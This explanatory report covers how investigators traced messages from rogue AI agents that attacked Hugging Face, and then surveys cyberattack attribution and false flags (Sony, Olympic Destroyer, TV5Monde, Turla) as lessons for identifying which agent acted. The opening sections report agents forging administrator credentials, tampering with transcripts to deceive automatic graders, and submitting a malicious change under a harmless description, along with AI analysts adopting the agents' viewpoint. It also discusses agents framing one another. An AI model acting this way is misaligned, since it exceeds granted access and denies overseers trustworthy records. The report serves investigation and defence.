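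The false entries probably didn't make messages much harder to trace. If agents had often posted messages that their transcripts didn't show, the investigators would have failed to find an action for many more than seven of the 100 messages. Even so, an entry in one of the 96 transcripts is weaker evidence that the agent ran the command shown.

Missing records were more common than false ones. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some broke off early. The investigators estimated that resets alone had erased 3–4% of what agents did after they found the board. The copy of the board also did not include agents' communication elsewhere, such as through files on outside services.

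Agents could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. Agents had first forged administrator credentials on the rebuilt server a week earlier, and others regained administrator access the day before the copy. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and thought they had little reason to do so. They considered it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any way that mattered, but they had no transcripts from July 14 to 19, when altering it would have been easiest.

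OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could cover, chose the transcripts they saw and could remove non-public information from their report. They could ask for more data, and often got it, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They saw no sign that the transcripts had been redacted, but they couldn't verify OpenAI's statement that they were complete. They also acknowledge that when they made judgement calls in drafting and editing, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

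### AI analysts reading AI records

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, especially since many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

The AI analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst writing up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators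 asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analyst lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed one. That doubt affects some of their findings more than others. An analyst would find it hard to fake a match between a message and a command, because a person can check by comparing the two texts, but could much more easily leave something out. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends on analysts reporting what they saw, and the investigators could check only a small part of the material.

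Hugging Face also used AI analysts to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. Hugging Face credits the analysts with separating real damage from decoy activity and with doing days of work in hours. At the time, it didn't know which model had attacked it, so it couldn't have been sure its analysts were running on a different one.

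### Two accounts of the same logs

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on August 26, and the reports appear to conflict on whether the agents' tampering worked. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs "in our actual transcripts", which OpenAI had supplied.

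Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read different logs, but OpenAI doesn't specify which logs it means. OpenAI used no grader that read transcripts in this test, so there may have been no grader that could be affected. Wijk and colleagues guess that such a grader would have read transcripts like theirs. If OpenAI's monitors also read transcripts like these, OpenAI's statement is wrong. Neither report resolves the conflict, because the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

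Both reports found that agents were trying to deceive automatic graders far more than they were trying to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries in its real transcript by July 13, though they couldn't rule it out. The reports date 38148c's discovery of Hugging Face credentials to within about a minute of each other, but Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14.

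Outsiders have little evidence to settle such differences. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report contains no code and omits the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference, while Hugging Face's July 29 account includes code and evidence from its own systems.

Critics have also faulted OpenAI for having no record that an outsider could verify. The agents noticed that anyone could forge a message and began signing theirs, but the investigators had no comparable way to check the transcripts. They couldn't prove that the set was complete, that nobody had changed an entry, or that an agent had really run the command its transcript showed. The agents didn't clearly solve the problem better than OpenAI did, since they signed few messages and their keys had no root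 of trust. The criticism is still fair, and OpenAI's published plans don't fully address it. The company promises stronger isolation and much more monitoring of what agents think and do, but doesn't mention making their transcripts tamper-evident.

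## How do governments and security firms decide who carried out a cyberattack?

Governments and security firms compare the traces of an attack with what they know about possible attackers, test rival explanations, and reach a conclusion, sometimes stating how confident they are. They usually start with less evidence than the investigators at OpenAI, who could search the attackers' own transcripts. The victim of a foreign hacker can examine only its own machines, unless an intelligence agency or another victim provides more evidence.

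### How, what, who and why

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes this work with the Q Model, named mainly after the questions investigators ask. At the tactical level, they ask how the attack worked, including how the intruder got in, which programs it ran and which servers it used. When hackers broke into the security company RSA in 2011, they started with an email entitled "2011 Recruitment Plan". An employee retrieved it from the junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which contained malicious code.

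At the operational level, analysts ask what kind of operation the attack was and who could have mounted it. They combine the technical findings with other information and develop competing explanations. Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, relied on details of one plant's machines that were hard to get, and its makers would have needed centrifuges of the same type for testing. Rid and Buchanan conclude that few governments, and probably nobody else, could have done this.

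The strategic question is who was responsible and why. Leaders and senior analysts answer it and are also supposed to check the work below them for weak assumptions. If enough depends on the answer, they may have a second team repeat the whole investigation.

Investigators can start at any level. For example, an intelligence source may reveal an attack before anyone finds a technical trace of it. Investigators tend to be less certain about why an attack happened than how, because forensic evidence can often establish how an intruder got in but rarely reveals a motive.

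Rid and Buchanan count communicating the result as part of attribution, partly because publication can bring in new evidence. For example, several companies and research institutes published analyses of different parts of Stuxnet. Attackers also react to publicity. When the security firm Kaspersky reported on a spying operation called Careto in February 2014, the operators shut it down within an hour. A slower shutdown might have suggested that a large bureaucracy had to approve it.

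The model's main idea is that attribution is a matter of degree, and its quality depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and how careful the attacker was. The stakes determine how much anyone will spend on it. A company that finds a breach with no obvious damage may improve its defences and never ask who was responsible.

More resources can make attribution easier, as the Moonlight Maze investigation shows. In 1998, American officials discovered that foreign spies had broken into the Defense Department, NASA and other institutions. The FBI's investigators were overwhelmed at first. A military team then added intercepted communications, human sources and past aerial or satellite images of suspected buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. This evidence allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable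 certainty.

High stakes can also distort attribution, since analysts may produce the finding their superiors expect. Rid and Buchanan give a hypothetical example in which Saudi investigators trace an attack to Saudi Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it.

### A machine, a person or a government

The question "Who did it?" can also have several correct answers. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates attribution to a machine, to the human who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. In his example, George, working from a computer in Greece, attacks a US Defense Department system through an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who mentioned having problems with activity at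 the site George attacked.

Network records could lead investigators to Karen's computer and perhaps from there to the one in Greece. They would need more evidence to show that George was sitting at it, because somebody else could have used his login. His typing rhythm might show that the same person carried out two attacks, but it would identify him only if investigators already had a sample of George's typing. Even proof against George wouldn't establish whether he acted for himself, the crime group or Russia. Lin argues that deciding who was responsible in this sense depends on law and policy as well as facts.

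Another of Lin's examples resembles the case of the deleted database. Bill's spreadsheet disappears from his work computer, and network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it. Susan says she did nothing. She could be lying or forgetful, someone could have tricked her into deleting the file, or someone could have impersonated her. The records are consistent with all four explanations.

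Investigators are sometimes more confident about which organisation carried out an attack than about which people did. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant reported on a hacking group it called APT1. Many of the intrusions came from internet addresses in Shanghai, most of the hackers' remote sessions used a Chinese keyboard setting, and the targets matched industries that China considered strategic. Mandiant was highly confident that APT1 belonged to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, which was based in the same area and had a similar mission. It acknowledged one other possibility, that a secret Chinese organisation had been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. Mandiant was far less sure of the individual hackers' real names.

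Governments can choose how precisely to identify an attacker. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found seven levels of precision in official accusations, from naming individuals who work for a particular state body down to naming only a hacking group. Naming a person makes sanctions or an arrest warrant possible, but may also require the government to show more evidence.

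### Which evidence is hard to forge

An attacker who wants somebody else to take the blame can fake some kinds of evidence far more cheaply than others. Rid and Buchanan describe language clues and working hours as easy to fake. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) counts malware among the more reliable evidence, because attackers can't easily disguise it without making it less effective. This makes sense for code that an attacker wrote for its own use, but not for tools that anyone can download. Judged by what a forger would need, the main kinds of evidence run roughly from easiest to hardest:

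| Evidence | Example | What a forger would need |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Spanish slang and Spanish computer settings in Careto | A few typed words and a changed setting |
| Timing | Servers that paused at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends in Shanghai | A schedule that fits another time zone |
| Motive | Targets in industries that a government wants to develop | A target that somebody else is known to want |
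| Code | Duqu, malware that shared private modules with Stuxnet | A copy of the code, which is easy to get for public tools and hard for private ones |
| Infrastructure | The same servers in several attacks | Control of a server that people associate with another attacker |
| Tradecraft | A group's usual methods over a long campaign | Consistent imitation at every step |
| Human and signals intelligence | Informants and intercepted calls or emails | A way to deceive sources the forger may not know about |

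The order can change from case to case. If a hacker breaks into a server that another group has used, the server's history will point to that group, perhaps with little extra work by the hacker. Infrastructure is still fairly good evidence, because attackers need working servers and save time and money by reusing them. Reused infrastructure can also expose a forger. It helped investigators identify Russian military intelligence as the attacker of the 2018 Winter Olympics despite the false signs it had planted, according to *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025).

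Unlike other evidence, ability can be faked in only one direction, because an expert can pretend to be a beginner but a beginner can't fake the knowledge that Stuxnet required. Evidence about ability is therefore better for ruling out weak suspects than for choosing among strong ones.

Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence usually came from attackers' mistakes. The man who ran Silk Road, a website for illegal drug sales, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier in a post asking for technical help. That post included an email address with his real name. A forger could stage a mistake like this, but would need to plant the older post years in advance.

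The evidence at the bottom of the table is the hardest to forge partly because it is secret. An attacker can't plant false clues for an informant or hidden monitor it doesn't know about. This also gives governments a reason not to publish such evidence, since it is less useful once attackers know where it came from.

### What a confidence level means

Investigators rarely find one decisive piece of evidence. Lin notes that they may rely on many clues that each point weakly to a suspect or on a few that point strongly. In its *Threat Attribution Framework*, the security firm TrendAI scores the strength of each piece of evidence and then tests its conclusion against other explanations.

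A confidence level summarises how good the evidence is. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces the scale that the FBI uses. High confidence generally means that a judgement rests on high-quality information from several sources, though it may still be wrong. Medium confidence means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or not well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or doubtful, or its sources are questionable, and that analysts should treat the judgement as preliminary.

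These levels are not probabilities. An analyst could think a suspect was very likely guilty and still have low confidence in that judgement because all the evidence came from one unreliable informant.

Under Sophos' *Confidence assessment*, another security firm's scale, analysts can reach high confidence only if they have also found little potential for deception. Without such a check, several sources can appear to corroborate one another when they all rely on the same planted clue.

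Officials sometimes have to attribute an attack without direct evidence. In C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018), Jim Richberg, the senior official for cyber at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, said analysts may then rely on similar past attacks, a plausible motive and the political context. They might have only moderate confidence, but Richberg said they still owed policymakers a judgement.

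Others have claimed more certainty than the FBI's scale allows. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, said that when the White House names a culprit, as it did for the Sony attack, "that's 100 percent" confidence, SC Magazine reported in *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*. Mueller writes that there is no internationally recognised forensic process for assigning confidence based on evidence, and that attributions often depend on limited evidence and the accuser's reputation.

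### The Sony attack

In November 2014, hackers wiped computers at the film studio Sony Pictures and published data they had stolen from it. On December 19, the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible and gave three technical reasons.

The FBI's evidence against North Korea included similarities between the malware used to delete Sony's data and malware it had already linked to the country, such as specific lines of code, encryption algorithms and methods of deleting data. The Sony malware also contained a fixed list of internet addresses, and addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with some of them. The FBI's statement, which BuzzFeed News reproduced, also compared the tools with those used in a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies, which the FBI blamed on North Korea.

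Two of these reasons depend on earlier attributions. If the FBI had been wrong about the older malware and the attack on South Korea, the similarities would still have linked the Sony attack to the same hackers, but not to North Korea. Another group could also have copied the code. The infrastructure was better evidence, but outsiders couldn't check how the FBI knew that certain addresses were North Korean or who had been using them.

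North Korea had an obvious motive, because Sony was about to release a comedy about a plot to kill the country's leader. But North Korea had complained about the film in public, so any other attacker who wanted to shift the blame would have known to imitate North Korea. Some security researchers doubted the FBI's finding and suspected a former Sony employee.

James Comey, the FBI's director, responded in January 2015 that the hackers had made a mistake. They had normally hidden their location by connecting through other computers, he said, but several times they had connected directly, from addresses that only North Koreans used. This made it much less likely that a former employee had acted alone, though people still had to trust the FBI about the addresses.

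The government may have had stronger evidence that it didn't publish. The FBI said it was withholding some information to protect sensitive sources and methods. According to Lin, American monitoring tools that were reportedly in place before the attack contributed to the attribution. Hidden monitors on the attackers' side could have recorded the operation as it happened, and a forger would have had great difficulty faking what they recorded.

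C4ISRNET reported that by September 2018 the Justice Department had publicly named North Korean hackers in the case. The attribution had moved from a government to particular people, which is Lin's middle level. The public evidence from December 2014 was good evidence that the attacker was one the FBI already knew. It was weaker evidence that this attacker worked for North Korea without the later disclosures and the evidence that stayed secret.

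### Evidence that outsiders can't check

When a government withholds its evidence, the accused can simply deny the charge. A former official told C4ISRNET that a Russian official at an international meeting defended North Korea by saying the United States hadn't provided enough evidence.

The same problem arose over Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. US intelligence agencies published their conclusions in January 2017, but *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* presumes that the details behind the attribution were in the classified version.

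Richberg thought governments could accuse attackers more often without giving much detail. For example, an official could say that the evidence came from the attacker's infrastructure without revealing which part or how it was accessed. This protects sources but doesn't let others check the claim. Eichensehr (2020) argues that governments should have to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check their accusations. Rid and Buchanan also favour openness, because it makes an accusation more credible, lets other experts improve on it and helps other potential victims defend themselves.

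UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' research institute on disarmament, recommends that states say how confident they are in their findings. Governments have been slow to follow such advice. Rupp and Paulus examined 164 official accusations by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, and found that only some mentioned evidence and only a few gave a level of confidence or likelihood.

States increasingly make accusations together, but this adds less evidence than the number of states suggests, because they may all be relying on the same intelligence report. Rupp and Paulus note that a state may support another's accusation without having made its own assessment.

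*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a Microsoft-sponsored study by the research organisation RAND, proposes a permanent body of experts from companies and other non-state organisations to investigate major cyberattacks. The body would publish its evidence as well as its findings, but would have no power to punish anyone. It would exclude governments because they often make accusations for political reasons and then can't share the evidence.

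They also acknowledge the main objection, that such a body could not solve some cases without secret intelligence. These would probably include many of the most important cases. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated attacks with high certainty. Excluding governments wouldn't make the body neutral, because many security firms sell their services to governments.

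No body like the one RAND proposed seems to be doing this work in 2026. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed an international attribution mechanism, but in 2021 the member states agreed only that future work "could also consider" how to develop common understandings on attribution. In 2023, Rupp and Paulus found that there had still been no comprehensive international debate about how states should make public accusations.

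### What carries over to AI agents

An operator investigating its own AI agents has a large advantage over a government investigating foreign hackers. It owns the machines, so it can examine them without a warrant or another country's permission. It can also monitor every agent from the start and decide in advance what to record. Governments can sometimes place monitors before an attack, as they reportedly did in the Sony case, but they have to guess where the attack will come from.

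The advantage shrinks when agents leave the operator's systems, as OpenAI's did when they stored files in an outside account. Investigators then face the same difficulty as with Karen's computer in Arkansas, because the system belongs to somebody else.

In cyberattacks between states, much of today's uncertainty concerns the link between hackers and the government they work for, according to ORF America. An operator looking into its own systems, by contrast, usually knows who runs the agents. Its main difficulty is finding out which agent instance acted, which is Lin's middle level.

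Tradecraft is little help in telling copies of one AI model apart, because they tend to write similar code, choose similar tools and make similar mistakes. Hacking groups develop different habits because their members are different people with different training. In the Hugging Face attack, a habit typical of the main model would have matched hundreds of suspects. Working hours don't help either, because agents can run around the clock, but exact times can still clear an agent that wasn't running when the act took place.

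Motive can distinguish between agents only if their tasks differ. If somebody had sabotaged the TypeScript version in Anthropic's turf war, both agents working in other languages would have had a motive. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had the same goal.

What each agent knew may be a better clue. Stuxnet's makers must have had details of one Iranian plant, and an agent's act can also depend on information that few others had. Suppose the script that deleted the company's database used a server address that appears in only one document and, according to the records, A and C opened that document but B didn't. B is then less likely to have written the script, even though it runs on the same model as the others. This clue works only while the information stays private, and the Hugging Face credentials didn't stay private.

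An operator also has the same credibility problem as a government, because it holds the evidence and has an interest in the result, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. But an operator has less excuse for secrecy than a government, which may expose an informant by publishing its evidence. Giving investigators full access to an operator's logs mainly risks exposing trade secrets and private data, which a confidentiality agreement can cover.

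## How have false flags misled investigators, and what exposed them?

Hackers have misled investigators by planting another group's name, code or tools. In the known cases, investigators discovered the deception because a planted clue didn't fit the other evidence, or because the hackers also left traces they hadn't thought to disguise.

### The attack on the Winter Olympics

On February 9, 2018, malware struck the computers behind the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), it also disabled gates and lifts at ski resorts.

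The attackers had got in through an IT company that worked for the Games. According to *Summary* (Fry and Rebo, 2020), an account of a later US indictment, the attackers stole login details from the company's network and took over an administrator's account. They then spread the malware to thousands of the company's computers and 30 of the organisers'.

Researchers called the malware Olympic Destroyer. Within days, different teams had blamed Russia, China and North Korea for it. Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, examined the resemblances behind these claims and found most of the resemblances weak.

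The evidence against North Korea linked Olympic Destroyer to the Lazarus group, which the FBI had blamed for the Sony attack without using that name. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and a branch of Lazarus had used one called evtchk.bat when it attacked a bank in Bangladesh. Both sets of malware also damaged large files in the same unusual way, overwriting only the first 4,096 bytes. But a security firm had published both details, so anyone could have copied them.

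The evidence against China came from the security firm Intezer. Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. A better clue was a function for generating encryption keys that Intezer had seen only in malware from another Chinese group, APT10.

Olympic Destroyer also resembled NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread around the world in June 2017. The two moved through networks and passed on stolen passwords in similar ways. Olympic Destroyer loaded four data structures from published code for an attack that NotPetya had used, but did nothing with them. Talos thought they were probably a trap for analysts, though they could have been left over from an abandoned feature.

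### A fingerprint that didn't fit the code

On February 13, researchers at Kaspersky found evidence against Lazarus that looked much stronger. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs include a linker, which joins a program's parts together and adds a hidden list called the Rich header. Each entry gives the type and version of a tool and the number of parts it produced, so a program with three C++ source files has a count of three for the C++ compiler. The linker scrambles the list with a simple key but stores the key alongside it, so anyone who knows the format can read the list.

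Two unrelated projects seldom produce the same list, so it serves as a kind of fingerprint. The list in Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the component that erased files, was identical to one in Lazarus malware and matched no other file known to Kaspersky, harmless or malicious.

Kaspersky has given two accounts of how its researchers reacted to the match with Lazarus. According to its press release, they tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then reconsidered because the motive and methods didn't fit what they found at an attacked site in South Korea. But *The devil's in the Rich header*, on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, says the match "felt like a false flag from the beginning". The researchers didn't publish the match until March, when they could also show that it was a forgery.

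They showed this by comparing the header with the program that contained it. According to the header, the wiper was built from three C++ files with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. The Lazarus program with the same header had been built that way. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its startup code came from Visual Studio 2010. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 version had a completely different header.

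An innocent explanation such as shared code couldn't account for this, because the standard 2010 linker would have listed the 2010 tools in the header and left out parts that weren't in the program. Somebody must have copied the header from Lazarus malware.

The researchers then found another version of the wiper, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its header appeared genuine. Its recorded build time was shortly after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, and it lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting a computer down. Securelist suggests the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. Attackers can easily fake a build time, but the upload time was recorded by the scanning service.

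None of this identified the forger. Kaspersky noted that APT28, a Russian-speaking group also called Sofacy, had earlier used the same privacy service and hosting company as the attackers. This was a weak clue because both companies sold their services to the public. Kaspersky still called the attribution an open question.

In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, a US grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, developed parts of Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. The alleged motive was retaliation for Russian athletes being barred from competing under their own flag after a doping scandal. Fry and Rebo add that, according to the indictment, the hackers created malware that looked North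 Korean.

An indictment is only an accusation, and the Justice Department's announcement doesn't give the evidence. But some of the allegations could hardly have come from studying malware, such as the claim that Andrienko and Pliskin celebrated the NotPetya attack. Prosecutors probably had messages or a witness for that. Reused servers had also helped investigators identify the GRU, according to *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*.

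If the indictment is right, the resemblance to NotPetya pointed to the real culprits, although Talos had good reason to suspect that part of it was planted. An investigator who ignored every clue that could have been planted would have missed it. Kaspersky's tentative clue seems to have pointed to the right agency but the wrong group, since researchers track Unit 74455 under other names, such as Sandworm.

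### A jihadist group with no past

On the evening of April 8, 2015, all 12 channels of the French network TV5Monde went off air. Hackers posted threats against France on the network's Facebook and Twitter pages in the name of the CyberCaliphate, a group that claimed to support Islamic State. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers also posted what they presented as identity cards and CVs of French soldiers' relatives. The claim was plausible because it came a few months after the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo.

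The hackers had established this false identity in advance. *Wave your false flags!* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016), a study of deception written by two Kaspersky researchers, traces the CyberCaliphate back to December 2014, when it took over an American newspaper's mobile app. It later hijacked social media accounts of US Central Command and Newsweek. By April, anyone who searched for the name would have found a record of pro-Islamic State hacking.

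The French government at first spoke of a terrorist attack, but its cybersecurity agency was more careful. The BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'* reports that the agency advised the network's director, Yves Bigot, to say only that the messages claimed to be from Islamic State. The public account changed about two months after the attack, when the magazine L'Express reported that French authorities now believed it came from Russia. The Independent's *TV5Monde hack* adds that judicial sources confirmed this.

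The CyberCaliphate had no known history before its first attacks, which was one reason for doubt. Activist hackers usually have some record before they take on a target like Central Command. The group's infrastructure was stronger evidence. The website where it published TV5Monde's data had an IP address in a block that APT28 had used, and the registration details of its domain led to other APT28 domains.

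ITnation's *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate* reproduces three explanations that the security firm Trend Micro considered in 2015 for the attack on TV5 Monde. APT28 and a group of activists might have broken in separately, APT28 might have given information to jihadists, or APT28 might have staged the whole attack. Trend Micro thought it highly unlikely that APT28 had helped jihadists, because the group had been targeting Islamic extremists. But a public stunt also seemed out of character for a group that normally spied in secret.

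Finding APT28's malware inside TV5Monde couldn't have ruled out that APT28 and the CyberCaliphate broke in separately. The website and domain were more useful because they connected the two groups. This wasn't proof either, since unrelated customers of a hosting company can have neighbouring addresses.

Bigot told the BBC that investigators had proved only that the attackers wanted to destroy the network and that the attack was linked to APT28. He doubted they would ever learn who had ordered it or why. The British government blamed Russian military intelligence (the GRU) in October 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*. France did so formally only in April 2025, ten years after the attack. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) presents no evidence about TV5Monde,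 so readers have to trust the government about the link between APT28 and the GRU.

### Real Iranian tools in Russian hands

Turla, a hacking group widely associated with Russia, could make its attacks look Iranian without forging anything, because it used tools and servers it had taken from Iranian hackers.

In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that Turla was using two spying programs called Neuron and Nautilus. In October 2019, NCSC's *Advisory* (2019) and a matching document from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2019) reported that the programs were very likely Iranian. Turla had broken into the Iranian hackers' systems and copied files, login details and lists of victims. It had also taken over Iranian control servers and used them to install its own malware on victims' machines. The agencies were almost certain that the Iranian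 hackers neither knew about this nor took part.

A victim who found Neuron would have had good reason to blame Iran. The program was Iranian, and nobody could send it valid commands without the right encryption keys. The choice of victims did little to distinguish Turla from the Iranian group, because both spied on organisations in the Middle East. SC Media reported that the campaign lasted 18 months, but the agencies don't identify any victim who blamed Iran. Turla was impersonating the Iranians, though it may have wanted their access more than their identity.

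Connection records helped reveal what had happened. On some machines, an address associated with Iranian hackers had installed a program, and an address associated with Turla later connected to the same copy. On other machines, where Turla already had its own malware, only Turla's addresses had connected.

Investigators also recovered a log from one victim's machine showing that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor (a hidden way into a computer) and marked possible finds "MAY BE SHELL". The Iranians would presumably have known where their own backdoors were, so the scan suggests an outsider was searching for them. It also makes it less likely that the Iranians were willing partners, because a partner could have given Turla a list of the backdoors.

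The case depends on earlier attributions, since the agencies had to know which addresses belonged to which group. But they also saw data moving from the Iranian hackers' systems to Turla's, which would be hard to explain if Iranians had been behind the whole campaign.

### Spies posing as a ransomware gang

In early 2026, the security firm Rapid7 investigated an intrusion that its report *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) links, with moderate confidence, to MuddyWater, a hacking group associated with Iran's intelligence ministry. The intrusion had looked like an ordinary attack by Chaos, a criminal group that rents out ransomware (malware that encrypts files to extort payment from their owners).

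The attackers demanded a ransom, and the victim's name appeared on the website where Chaos publishes stolen data. *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security firm NCC Group thought MuddyWater had put significant effort into the disguise.

But the attackers didn't encrypt any files, according to SC Media's *Iranian threat group used Chaos ransomware as a ‘false flag,’ researchers say*. They also told the victim by email to look for a note with login details for a negotiation chat, and nobody found the note, SecurityWeek reports. The missing encryption alone would be weak evidence, because criminals can extort money by threatening to publish stolen data, but a gang that wanted to be paid would have had a stronger reason to make sure the victim could reach it.

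These mismatches cast doubt on the criminal story, and a code-signing certificate and control servers linked the attack to MuddyWater. Moderate confidence in that link seems right, because Turla's thefts show that one group can obtain another's servers and keys. Chaos also rents out its ransomware, so MuddyWater may have been a real customer, in which case its use of the brand was partly genuine.

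The disguise could help the attackers even if it didn't last. Rapid7 warned that extortion could distract defenders from the remote-access tools the attackers had installed to maintain their access. Similarly, an operator that stops an innocent agent first can lose time while the guilty agent still has access.

### Clues made for a particular investigator

Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade describe further false flags, including these:

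| Operation | Planted clue | Apparent culprit | What didn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Atlas | Arabic and Hindi text and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen" in malware for phones | Several countries at once | The clues contradicted one another, and the targets and documents resembled an older operation that was probably Russian-speaking |
| Lazarus attacks, including Sony | Activist names such as "Guardians of Peace" | Independent activists | The groups had no visible existence outside the attacks |
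| Duqu 2.0 | "ugly.gorilla", the nickname of an indicted Chinese officer | APT1, the Chinese army group | Parts of the code resembled the original Duqu, and APT1 would have needed its source code |
| TigerMilk | A signature made with a stolen certificate that Stuxnet's makers had also used | Stuxnet's makers | The certificate had expired years earlier, and the malware was clumsy |

Some of these clues had no practical use. An expired certificate couldn't help TigerMilk get past security checks, so Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could think of no reason to use it except to mislead. The forged Rich header didn't help Olympic Destroyer erase files either. But a useless feature isn't always planted, because programs often contain leftovers. Some of the odd phrases in Cloud Atlas, for example, may have come from borrowed code.

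A planted clue also has to suit the people who will find it. Experts thought it ridiculous that APT1 could be behind Duqu 2.0, but "ugly.gorilla" might have convinced a company's technician who searched for it online. The forged Rich header was meant for experts, and Kaspersky believed that nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before, so the forgers were relying on somebody thinking to check it.

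Turla planted one of the most effective decoys in the study. In November 2012, a European victim became suspicious and called in its incident response team, which left the infected machine online while it investigated. Turla noticed, installed a rare Chinese spying program called Quarian, and deleted its own malware. Quarian contacted servers in Beijing that had nothing to do with Turla. The team spent many hours tracing them and assumed that a Chinese group had attacked. Quarian's rarity made it a better distraction, because a more common program would have taken less time to identify.

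The study's own attributions need some caution. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade withheld part of their evidence. They also suggest that APT28 may have been behind the Yemen Cyber Army, a supposed activist group that many researchers considered an Iranian front. Their case includes a possible Russian motive and the Yemen Cyber Army's use of email and hosting services that APT28 favoured. They admit this isn't solid proof. An Iranian group could have used the same services by chance, or to look Russian.

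### Did B write the script?

The company with the deleted database has a script that names agent B in its first line, but A could have added the name as easily as Duqu's developers typed "ugly.gorilla". The company might look for a less obvious clue, such as an author name stored in the file's hidden data, but the Rich header was also obscure, and it was easy to copy. It would be more useful to check whether A could have written to the place where the company found the clue.

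Claims of responsibility are just as easy to fake. In November 2026, after a series of attacks on shop freezers in Europe, two pro-Russian groups claimed to have hacked refrigeration equipment. *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?* (Shakirov, 2026) found that they gave no specific evidence and made their claims less than nine hours after a news channel had suggested they might be responsible. Days later, France blamed an Iranian military unit for the October attacks on about 700 French shops. It cited Farsi text, which is easy to fake, but also tools and infrastructure, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). France didn't address the November attacks, so its finding doesn't disprove the groups' whole claim. If B confessed only after somebody had suggested that it was guilty, the company should be similarly doubtful.

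The company can also check whether the script's first line matches its code. If the first line dates the script to March but the code uses a database feature the company added in June, somebody must have edited the script later or written a false first line. This wouldn't prove framing, because any agent can edit an old script and forget to update its first line. A wrong Rich header needs more explanation, because Microsoft's linker writes that header automatically.

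A might also make fewer mistakes than a human forger. The people behind Olympic Destroyer copied one feature of Lazarus malware but used different tools for the rest. A's code would probably resemble B's without any effort, because both run on the same model.

The company would do better with evidence that A didn't know about. Olympic Destroyer's makers apparently overlooked the second copy of their wiper, and Turla left its scanning log on a victim's machine. The company's equivalent could be a network record showing which agent's container sent the command to the server. A might still find out about the record by reading documentation or settings, so the company should also store it where the agents can't change it.

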